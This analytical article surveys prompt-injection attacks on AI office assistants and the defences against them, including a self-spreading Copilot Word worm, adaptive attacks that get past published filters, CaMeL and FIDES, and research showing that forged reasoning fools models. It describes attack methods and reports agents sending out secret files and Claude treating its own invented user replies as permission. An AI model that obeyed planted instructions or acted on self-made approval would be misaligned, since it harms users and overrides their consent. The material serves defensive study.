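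According to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, the researcher's report contains no public evidence that anyone has used the technique against a real organisation. The demonstration installed no malware, and the instruction took effect only when somebody used an infected document with Copilot, not when they opened or shared it.

Måløy calls his work one of the first public demonstrations of a self-propagating AI worm in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, also describes it as a full self-replicating worm. It is a worm in the sense that each copy can produce more copies, but it depends on employees to choose the sources, start Copilot and pass the files around, whereas the 1988 worm moved between computers by itself. It would spread at the pace of office work, and could spread more slowly if people wrote some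 of their documents without Copilot. It is still stronger evidence than Morris II about the products companies use, because Måløy tested one that Microsoft was selling.

### When copying spreads and when it dies out

Whether a copied instruction would spread through a company depends on the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces. For documents, this is the product of three quantities:

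chance of copying × documents derived × chance of being read again

The chance of copying is the probability that the assistant reproduces the instruction in a new document. The number of documents derived is how many new documents employees make, with the assistant's help, from each document that carries the instruction. The chance of being read again is the probability that somebody later uses one of those new documents as a source. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real company, so the figures here are invented.

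Suppose the assistant copies the instruction half the time, employees derive four documents from each carrier, and 30% of those documents later serve as sources:

0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6

Each carrier in use leads to 0.6 others on average. After five rounds the expected number is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the chain has almost certainly ended. Counting the original, one planted document would take effect an average of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times in all. Now suppose the assistant copies more reliably and employees reuse half of the documents:

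0.8 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.6

The expected number of carriers in use is then about 10 after five rounds and 110 after ten. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections, which spread if each case causes more than one new case on average and otherwise die out.

Even in the second example, some chains would die out early by chance. Each of the four derived documents has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of carrying the instruction on. If these chances are independent, the probability q that the chain eventually dies out satisfies q = (0.6 + 0.4q)⁴, so q is about 0.23. If an attacker planted five such documents in different parts of a company, the chance that all five chains would die out is only about 0.06%.

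The average can also hide large differences between documents. Employees probably derive few documents from most reports, but they might derive 40 from a popular template. With the cautious figures from the first example, an infected template would lead to 0.5 × 40 × 0.3 = 6 new carriers in use. A company that can check only some of its files should therefore start with the ones people copy most.

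Copying also tends to become less reliable over a long chain, but in the Morris II tests the decline began only after the 11th step. At a growth rate of 1.6 per step, a company would have about 176 carriers in use by then.

According to this calculation, defenders can eventually end the spread without stopping every injection. In the second example, reducing the chance of copying from 0.8 to below 0.5 would be enough. A filter that fails 40% of the time could do that, although it would be nearly useless against an attacker who needs to steal one file once. Gridinsoft recommends checking documents an assistant has produced before anyone uses them as sources, which reduces the third quantity instead.

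But these quantities can change, because an attacker can respond to a defence. Microsoft's April update brought the chance of copying Måløy's original text down to roughly zero, but he raised it again by rewording the text.

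## 2024 to 2026: Defences tested by attackers who adapt

Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker revises it based on how the defence responds, as Måløy did with Copilot for Word. Developers have often tested prompt injection defences on a fixed list of known attacks. A good result on such a list is weak evidence that a defence would stop someone as persistent as Måløy.

Developers can train the model to give outside text less authority, mark or filter that text, or use ordinary software to restrict what the assistant may do after reading it. Microsoft describes marking and filtering as probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed. Training is also probabilistic. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but considers deterministic detection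 of injections an unsolved research problem.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

The instruction hierarchy became a training method in April 2024. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models at the time ran every instruction with full privileges, like a computer that lets any visitor act as administrator. They wanted a model to follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it was consistent with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a customer may ask a car dealer's assistant to speak Spanish but may not order it to sell a car for a dollar.

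The researchers generated two kinds of training examples. To teach the model which instructions to follow, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts with different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as though the whole request had come from the developer. To teach it which instructions to ignore, they added a conflicting instruction and trained the model to answer as it would have without that instruction. A second model wrote injections for web search results and was rewarded when they confused the first model.

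Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version given only ordinary training. Resistance to attack improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks deliberately left out of the training, including injections in the results of tools other than the browser, so the model had learned more than the specific examples. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without the special training, worked much less well. But the trained model handled harmless requests worse in two tests built from borderline cases, and the researchers thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

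Developers trained Meta SecAlign, a 2025 model, to resist injections through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies preference training to a hierarchy of five levels. It gives more weight to serious breaches, such as a tool result overriding the platform's safety rules, than to conflicts between two low-ranking instructions. Earlier published methods used at most three or four levels and did not account for the seriousness of a breach in training.

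This training makes it more important for the application to attach the right role tags. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that even ordinary training data strengthen the hierarchy, because in recorded conversations the model nearly always obeys instructions under high-ranking tags. The model therefore learns to give more weight to any text under such a tag, even a stranger's email that the application has mislabelled.

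### Marking and filtering outside text

Microsoft's marking technique, Spotlighting, shows the model which text came from outside sources. The application can put random markers around the outside text, insert a special character between its words, or rewrite it in a standard code the model can decode. In each case, the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The three versions differ in how easy they are to build, how well they protect against prompt injection, and how much they interfere with the assistant's work.

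Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for injections, is a classifier trained on known attack techniques in several languages and updated as new ones appear. When it flags a text, the application has to block it or take some other precaution, and the company's security staff can see the alert alongside their other warnings. Microsoft's researchers have also built TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity instead of the text. It compares the activity before and after the model reads outside material, looking for signs that the model has taken up a different task.

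Microsoft expects some injections to get through, so it adds another layer of defence to limit the damage. Administrators can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Requiring employees to approve emails before they are sent is another strong safeguard, if they read what they approve. If they are asked too often, they will start to click without reading, a problem known as confirmation fatigue.

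### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's safety rules. Attacks on those two succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. The table gives the results for the ten meant to stop prompt injection.

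| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% for each |
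| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the assistant again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Some of these defences had seemed very effective in earlier tests on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack, with a fixed collection of planted attacks. Those attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Training on known attacks had evidently not prepared the models for new phrasings, and other researchers tried to explain this failure in 2026.

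Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attacker and one group of people. One program worked from the model's internal numbers, another was a language model that learned from its successes, and a third kept its most promising attempts and varied them. The people were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selection of the challenges, the third program succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the program, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one entrant beat it.

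These rates do not predict how often a real attack on an office assistant would succeed. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the program that attacked the filters could see how confident each filter was. An outsider who emails Dana does not have these advantages. The results also do not rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. They do show that a determined attacker can beat each of these defences, which the developers' own tests had not revealed.

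Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence sound, even if every attack fails, much as Willison argued in 2022. They still consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. Adding more filters did not solve the problem in their tests, because the attacks got past several at once.

### A contest on an email assistant

Microsoft ran a public contest under conditions closer to those in an office. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. An entrant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or for information on a topic. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest version, the message had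 to contain a profit forecast from another email.

Entrants knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked. They couldn't see what the assistant wrote, but the organisers told them which of these steps each email had completed. A real attacker wouldn't get this feedback from the victim, but could get something similar by buying a licence for the same product and practising on it.

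In the first phase, entrants submitted about 371,000 emails, of which some 3,000 (0.8%) succeeded. Emails forceful enough to control the model were also easier for the filters to detect. The model called the email tool in 19% of the cases that a filter detected, but in only 4% of those that escaped detection.

The overall rate of 0.8% makes the defences look stronger than they were, because a team could fail hundreds of times and still win. So Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The table gives that share for the profit-forecast task with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model trained to respect the instruction hierarchy. The other columns cover the whole first phase.

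| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success | Working attacks detected in a later replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Does not detect attacks |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| A language model asked to spot injections | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All of them together | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.8% for the filters combined |

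Microsoft's production filter was the weakest of the detectors. For the replay, the researchers had set it to raise no false alarms on their sample of harmless emails, which also made it miss more attacks. A more basic problem is that work email is full of instructions, and many winning entries read like a message from a hurried colleague. A language model that can consider whom an instruction is addressed to does better, though it costs much more to run.

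Combining the defences helped more here than it had for Nasr and colleagues. In the second phase, Microsoft strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of the earlier attacks, and no team beat GPT-4o mini when all the defences were active. The result is encouraging, but the phase lasted only five weeks, and the researchers could not tell which improvement mattered because so many things changed at once. The attacks had also improved. The original version of Prompt Shields detected only 42.5% of the working attacks from the second phase.

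Newer models resisted the old attacks better but not completely. When the researchers replayed contest emails without adapting them, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. Against Meta SecAlign, 32% succeeded, compared with 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The researchers then had a model write 500 new emails based on the techniques that had worked, and 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. No one revised the emails that failed, so these two figures do not show what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

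### What a success rate of 1% means

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The attempts could be 100 emails to Dana or one email to each of 100 employees. At the 2% rate for GPT-5.2, about 35 different emails would give an even chance.

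The assumption that attempts are independent can make the formula overstate or understate an attacker's chances. Resending an unsuccessful email may be pointless, because whatever stopped it the first time will probably stop it again. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula implies. A company can also change the odds by noticing failed attempts, since an attacker who triggers an alert may lose the element of surprise. The contest had no penalty for being caught.

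Developers publish attack success rates for their new models in reports called system cards or model cards. Two rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar knowledge, a similar number of attempts and the same filters to get past. A card may give the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of targets compromised within a fixed number of attempts, and the second figure will normally be higher. Nasr and colleagues cite xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 as an example of an evaluation that reused a fixed set of known attacks. The choice of attacks can greatly affect the success rate. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on existing benchmarks for agents, about a hundredth of the rate in their replay.

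Filters have a different arithmetic problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives a million emails, of which ten are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 attacks caught

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Security staff can't investigate 10,000 emails to find ten attacks, and if the assistant silently ignores everything the filter flags, employees will get answers that leave out ordinary mail.

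Making the filter less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. It is also hard to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues included 300 synthetic emails in the material they used to calibrate their filters. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none of the 300. A company would have to test the filter on many thousands of its own emails to tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

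### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, restricts the assistant's actions according to where its information came from. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked works this way. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, one that can act and another that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

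Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send the supplier's new delivery date to Tom. A privileged model reads her request, but not the supplier's email, and writes a plan as a short computer program: find the email, extract the date, look up Tom's address and send him the date. A quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the email and returns a date. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan. An instruction in the email to forward Dana's mailbox does not affect the plan, because the privileged model never sees it.

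The email can still affect the values that the plan uses. The quarantined model might return the wrong date. If Dana had asked the assistant to reply to the address given in the email, the model might have returned an address the attacker controls. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a rule that allows or refuses the call. A rule for payments, for instance, could refuse any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source.

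Nikolaou and colleagues added a check on the whole plan before the assistant carries out any of it. Their software converts the plan into a map of all the steps it could take and tests the map against rules such as this one:

always (payment → recipient and amount come from trusted sources)

If the plan breaks a rule, the software shows the privileged model where, and the model can try to repair the plan. This keeps the assistant from finding out only at the last step that the rules don't allow it to finish. The check is conservative about repeated steps, so it also blocks some safe plans.

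Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a hostile sentence that Dana pastes into her own message reaches the privileged model. An observer may also learn something from how long a task takes or how many times the assistant repeats a step. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the AgentDojo tasks. They give no figure for the same assistant without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many tasks failed because of the protection. They estimate that the second model adds more than ten seconds to a request that involves ten emails.

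### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft's researchers built a related system called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label with two parts. One part records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. Suppose the assistant combines the supplier's email with an internal budget that Dana and Tom can open:

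(untrusted; Dana, supplier) + (trusted; Dana, Tom) = (untrusted; Dana)

Software outside the model applies two rules to these labels. The assistant may take an action with consequences, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send information only to people on the label's list of readers. A company can combine the rules or use different ones for different tools. Neither rule depends on the attacker's wording, because the software compares labels and doesn't try to recognise an attack.

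Applying these rules strictly would make an assistant almost useless, because reading a single outside email would make everything afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Tom. The main model receives only a name that stands for the emails. It passes this name to a quarantined model, which summarises the emails, and gets back a second name that stands for the summary. It then uses the second name to have the email tool send the summary to Tom. The text of the emails does not influence the choice of tool or recipient. The summary may still be wrong, because one of the emails could contain instructions that made the quarantined model leave things out.

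Some tasks cannot be planned without information from untrusted content. If Dana wants a calendar entry only when an email asks for a meeting, the main model's next step depends on whether the email does. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a company may decide that an answer this limited is safe to act on. The email's sender can still control which answer the model gives, but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

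Costa and colleagues prove that, given correct labels, their method can stop the assistant from copying confidential data directly to somewhere an outsider can see. The proof does not cover what an outsider might infer from which tools the assistant uses and in what order. Preventing that as well would rule out too much ordinary work. To set the labels in their experiments, they marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the test attacks used it. A company cannot know what data future attacks will use, so it would have to decide for itself which sources to trust.

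With GPT-4o, 152 of the test attacks succeeded without protection, and the researchers counted none with the rules switched on. They excluded a few that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted as successes, including some in which the injection changed the text of an answer without changing the assistant's actions or leaking anything. Excluding those cases is consistent with what FIDES promises, but a company might well care about them. In Måløy's demonstration, for example, the hidden text altered the figures in a report.

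The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | No protection | Rules, without hiding data | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an assistant that followed the same rules without hiding data, but a company deciding whether to adopt it would care more that it completed 34 points fewer than an assistant with no protection. Some of this loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks told the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names that stood for hidden data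 or read something it didn't need.

A better model can correct the second kind of failure. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Its average lead over the assistant that did not hide data grew to 16 points. With the rules switched off, the extra work of handling hidden data lowered its score by only 6.3 points compared with an ordinary assistant. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and a current one would probably do better, but no model could complete the tasks that the rules prohibit. In July 2025 Microsoft described FIDES as research towards its next generation of defences, not as part of Copilot.

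### When the assistant reads its own answer again

When an assistant copies an instruction from a planted email into its summary, the instruction becomes part of the model's own answer and so ranks higher in the instruction hierarchy at the next turn. Training a model to follow the hierarchy could therefore make it more likely to obey the instruction. Wallace and colleagues trained on examples with hostile instructions in user messages and search results, but not in the model's own earlier answers.

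Spotlighting marks the email, but the model writes its summary without the marks. Prompt Shields checks material from outside, and the summary no longer looks like outside material. Developers could mark or check the assistant's earlier answers too, but they would have to think of doing so, and every extra check adds false alarms.

FIDES deals with this case more directly by giving the model's answer the combined label of everything the model read to write it, so a summary based on untrusted text is also untrusted. An attacker's line copied into the summary can still mislead the model at the next turn, but the software will refuse any consequential action that results. CaMeL likewise treats the quarantined model's output as untrusted while carrying out a plan. If the application later gives the summary to the privileged model as part of the conversation, it has to keep the untrusted label,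 or the attacker's line will reach the model that makes the plans.

Imitating the assistant's output does not change the labels either, because FIDES labels text according to where it came from. Abdelnabi and colleagues found forged summaries among the techniques that worked in their contest, and a filter or a trained model may mistake one for the assistant's own work. But none of these defences addresses output declared harmful, because the user's request is trusted and the answer contains nothing from outside.

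Neither design checks the final answer by default. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless, but note that developers can apply the rules to replies too. Developers would need to do this in a product that displays images, because EchoLeak sent its data out through a displayed answer. Tallam and Miller propose having another model inspect CaMeL's answers for copied instructions, but that model would again be a filter that an adaptive attacker can try to fool.

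Labels can also be lost during ordinary office work. FIDES normally treats whatever the user types as trusted, so the attacker's line loses its label if Dana copies the summary into her next request. The same happens if she saves the summary in a report and the file doesn't preserve the label.

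## 2026: Measuring how models mistake planted text for their own reasoning

FIDES keeps its labels outside the model, where ordinary software can check them. Within the model's context, only the role tags show where each passage came from. Ye and colleagues tested how far models rely on those tags and concluded that a model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. If a command on a web page sounds like a user's request, the model tends to treat it as one, even when it is tagged as tool output. They call this role confusion and argue that it causes prompt injection.

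Training is a plausible cause of this confusion. Developers using GPT-3 got useful answers by labelling the lines of a conversation with the speakers' names, and tags later formalized this practice. In almost every training conversation, the tag and the style agree, because text under the user tag reads like a person's request and text under the chain-of-thought tag reads like reasoning. The model can therefore do well in training by relying on either. An attacker can't insert a genuine tag into a well-built application, but can write in any style.

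### The role probe

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer based on the surrounding text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property of the text from these activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be no use here because it could learn to recognise the style of each role instead of the effect of the tag.

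Ye and colleagues avoided this by using 250 passages of non-conversational web text. They made five versions of each passage, each wrapped in a different tag (system, user, chain of thought, assistant or tool), which gave about 1,250 sequences for each model. They kept the wording identical and added filler where necessary to keep the passages at comparable positions, so the probe could distinguish the versions only by their tags.

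The probe gives each role a score and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If hₜ stands for the model's activations at token t, then

P(role | hₜ) = exp(w · hₜ + b) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the roles

Here w is a list of weights and b a constant, both learned separately for each role. The probe is called linear because each score is only a weighted sum of the activations. Ye and colleagues named the probability for the chain of thought "CoTness":

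CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

This is the probability the probe assigns to token t being under the chain-of-thought tag, given the model's activations at that token. They defined Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness in the same way. They accepted a probe only if it worked on unseen web text and on real conversations with the correct tags.

### A conversation about tomatoes

The first test used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The researchers asked it how to grow tomatoes and recorded two turns of conversation, including the model's reasoning. They then fed the conversation back to it in three versions and measured the average CoTness of the passages that had originally been reasoning.

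| Version of the conversation | CoTness of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything under a user tag | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's questions averaged 3% CoTness and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. Removing the tags made almost no difference. In the last version, every word was under a user tag, yet the reasoning scored only 2% for Userness. Ye and colleagues infer that tags and style produce the same signal inside the model, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

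The researchers repeated the test on four open models with 200 conversations that began with real users' messages. Each model wrote its own answers, so it would later read text in its own style. This time they put the conversations under tool tags, as happens when an assistant retrieves a planted email. If the tags determined the result, Userness and Assistantness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

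| Model | User text under user tags: Userness | User text under tool tags: Userness | User text under tool tags: Toolness | Assistant text under tool tags: Assistantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

The wrong tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. In three of the four models, it had no greater effect on text in the assistant's style. This may help explain why ChatGPT followed an instruction in another model's summary in Tenable's conversation injection.

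For system text, position was a stronger cue than the tag. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context approached 100% Systemness, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This could explain why models tend to neglect the later parts of long system prompts.

These measurements do not prove that the model's activations no longer encode the tag. The probe's training data included no text whose style contradicted its tag, so the probe was not trained to ignore style. A probe trained on such text might find a trace of the true tag elsewhere in the activations. Toolness rose from about 5% or less under user tags to between 9% and 20% under tool tags, so some trace clearly survives.

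The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, all between 20 and 120 billion parameters and all since superseded. A linear probe can find a role only if the model represents it in a fairly simple way. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated the chain of thought. The model in the gardening test, gpt-oss-20b, was unusually good at separating the chain of thought. The CoTness results may therefore be harder to reproduce in other models than the Userness results.

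### Forged reasoning

A model has good reason to trust its own reasoning, which would be of little use if the model had to recheck every conclusion before using it. Ye and colleagues tested whether an outsider could exploit that trust. In user messages and tool results, they planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. A model that recognised the passage as outside text should have examined the argument and rejected it.

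The researchers used 313 harmful requests from a standard test. Without the forgery, the attack success rate was 0% to 4%. With it, the rate was 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models and over 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. The researchers tried each request once and did not revise those that failed. The attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other developers (GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2).

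A second experiment more closely resembled the work of an office assistant. An agent with access to a file of simulated passwords had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to send the file, even if the upload failed. Across 100 pages, the command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In one published example, the agent sent the file even though the user had warned it about hidden commands and it had noted in its own reasoning that uploading secrets was forbidden.

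To find out why the forgeries worked, Ye and colleagues varied the argument and the style separately. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it in ordinary prose, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently responded much more to the passage's style than to its argument.

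A rewrite changes many things at once, so the researchers also tried narrower edits on gpt-oss-20b. Changing the pronouns lowered success only to 58%. Replacing one characteristic phrase lowered it to 42%, and turning the clipped sentences into ordinary ones lowered it to 26%. These figures are more useful for comparing the edits than as absolute rates, because the paper gives the model's starting point as 61%, which is also the average for all six models, but elsewhere puts this model above 80%.

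### Confusion as a predictor of success

The probe showed a similar pattern inside gpt-oss-20b. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because the forgeries exaggerated its style. The same arguments averaged 29% after the rewrite. When the researchers sorted all 626 attempts by CoTness, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. This gap is less impressive than it sounds because the sample combined forgeries in the model's style with plain rewrites, and the researchers already knew that the forgeries worked better.

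Their test of ordinary injection is more convincing. They made 1,000 attempts to get an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to send out a private file. They used the same command each time but placed it in 212 framings, which attributed it to the user, a tool, the assistant, or nobody. They measured the Userness of the command's own words. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

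A framing that claims to come from the user might simply be a better attack for some other reason. To allow for this, Ye and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included the claimed role:

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + an adjustment for the claimed role

With the claimed role held constant, each 10-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplies an attack's odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601), so a 20% chance of success would become about 31%. Userness therefore predicts success even among framings with the same claimed role, and the researchers can measure it before the model generates any text.

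They suggest that a developer could use this to detect injections by looking for text whose measured role differs from its tag. They did not test such a detector, and it would be hard to use in an office because requests in harmless work email could score high for Userness too. It would also need the model's activations, which developers of closed models do not normally give their customers.

Role confusion may also help explain failures of the instruction hierarchy that involve no planted text. In 160 conflicts between a system prompt and a user's message, the ratio of Systemness to Userness partly predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. The ratio had an area under the curve of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. This is a useful improvement, but it leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

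### Remembering attacks or recognising roles

A model can resist an injection in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call role perception and attack memorisation. In role perception, the model recognises that a passage is tool output, so it can ignore any command in it, however the attacker phrases it. A model that doesn't recognise this may still refuse through attack memorisation, because the command resembles an attack from its training, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on memorisation, which would explain why defences that do well on fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt.

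The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The experiments show that roles are easy to forge in these models. They do not show that any particular refusal depends on attacks the model learned in training, and a model could combine both methods.

Even when memorisation works, it can have a drawback, because a model that learns to treat text resembling forged reasoning as suspect may also have to treat its own reasoning that way. Ye and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning, but apparently by detecting that a passage did not sound like their own reasoning. Ye, commenting online as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks teaches models to rely less on their reasoning. A model's written reasoning would then be a poorer guide to what it is about to do, making the model harder to supervise.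 He presents this as an impression, not a measurement. Better resistance still matters to a company whose assistant might otherwise have sent out a private file.

Progress against other injections has been slower. Ye and colleagues cite a test from May 2026 in which a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. They expect higher success rates from people who revise their attacks.

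Their write-up also describes role confusion that happens without an attacker. Claude has sometimes written text in its own turn that reads like a command from the user, then treated it as a real command in later turns. For example, Dana's assistant might ask whether to confirm the delivery, write the reply it expects from her, and take that reply as her permission in the next turn. The write-up links to several examples but doesn't report how often this happens. An application can protect against it by requiring Dana to press a button and having ordinary software check that she did, since the model can't press the button by writing that she agreed.

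### A dispute about cause

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion causes injection, not just that it predicts it. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated some of the experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. Using 16 harmful prompts, he found the same pattern: forgeries in the model's style scored higher for CoTness and succeeded more often than plain rewrites. But he doubted that the probe was measuring what made the attacks work. The style might raise CoTness and also make the model comply for a different reason.

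He tried to settle this with steering, which changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. Adding the probe's CoT direction to the activations raised CoTness as expected but hardly affected the success rate. He first concluded that CoTness had no influence, but withdrew that conclusion because a second test showed that his method was too weak to detect one. In that test, he used a direction drawn from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed the outcome but hardly did. Success went from 25% to 19% when he pushed refused attacks toward compliance, and from 75% to 62% when he pushed successful ones toward refusal.

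He next tried activation patching, replacing the activations for a forgery with those for its plain rewrite. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much, so the result did not show that role was responsible.

Mogford found two other reasons for doubt. About 95% of the difference in activations between the forgeries and their rewrites lay outside the directions the probe uses for roles. Among passages in the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which attacks would succeed. Neither finding is decisive, because there were only 16 prompts.

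In his reply, Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure role confusion and are not how the model produces it. He based the causal claim on the 1,000 agent attempts, using a method economists call instrumental variables. When researchers can't control a suspected cause directly, they look for something else that changes it, which here was the framing around a fixed command. Compliance could not have caused the Userness, because the researchers measured Userness first. Ye argued that any hidden third factor would have to respond to both genuine tags and false claims about the speaker, and also influence compliance, so it would effectively be role perception. He accepted that the case was weaker for forged reasoning, because a rewrite changes so much at once.

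The approach depends on the framing affecting compliance only through the perceived role, which is hard to guarantee. A framing that resembles the start of a new message might also lead the model to follow the command more often by making it stand out from the rest of a long web page. Ye and colleagues held the command's wording constant but could not control how much it stood out.

Steering has since worked in agents, which is better evidence for their claim. Experimenters measured how gpt-oss-20b's activations differed when the same command was framed as the user's and as tool output. Adding that difference raised attack success from near zero to nearly 80%, and subtracting it reduced success to almost nothing. The experiment used one model and does not resolve the question for forged reasoning.

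### Models that know the rule and break it

A model might also correctly recognise where an instruction came from and follow it anyway. Changing how the model perceives roles would not be enough to correct that. This failure is difficult to distinguish from mistaking the instruction's source by testing from the outside, because the model does the same thing in both cases.

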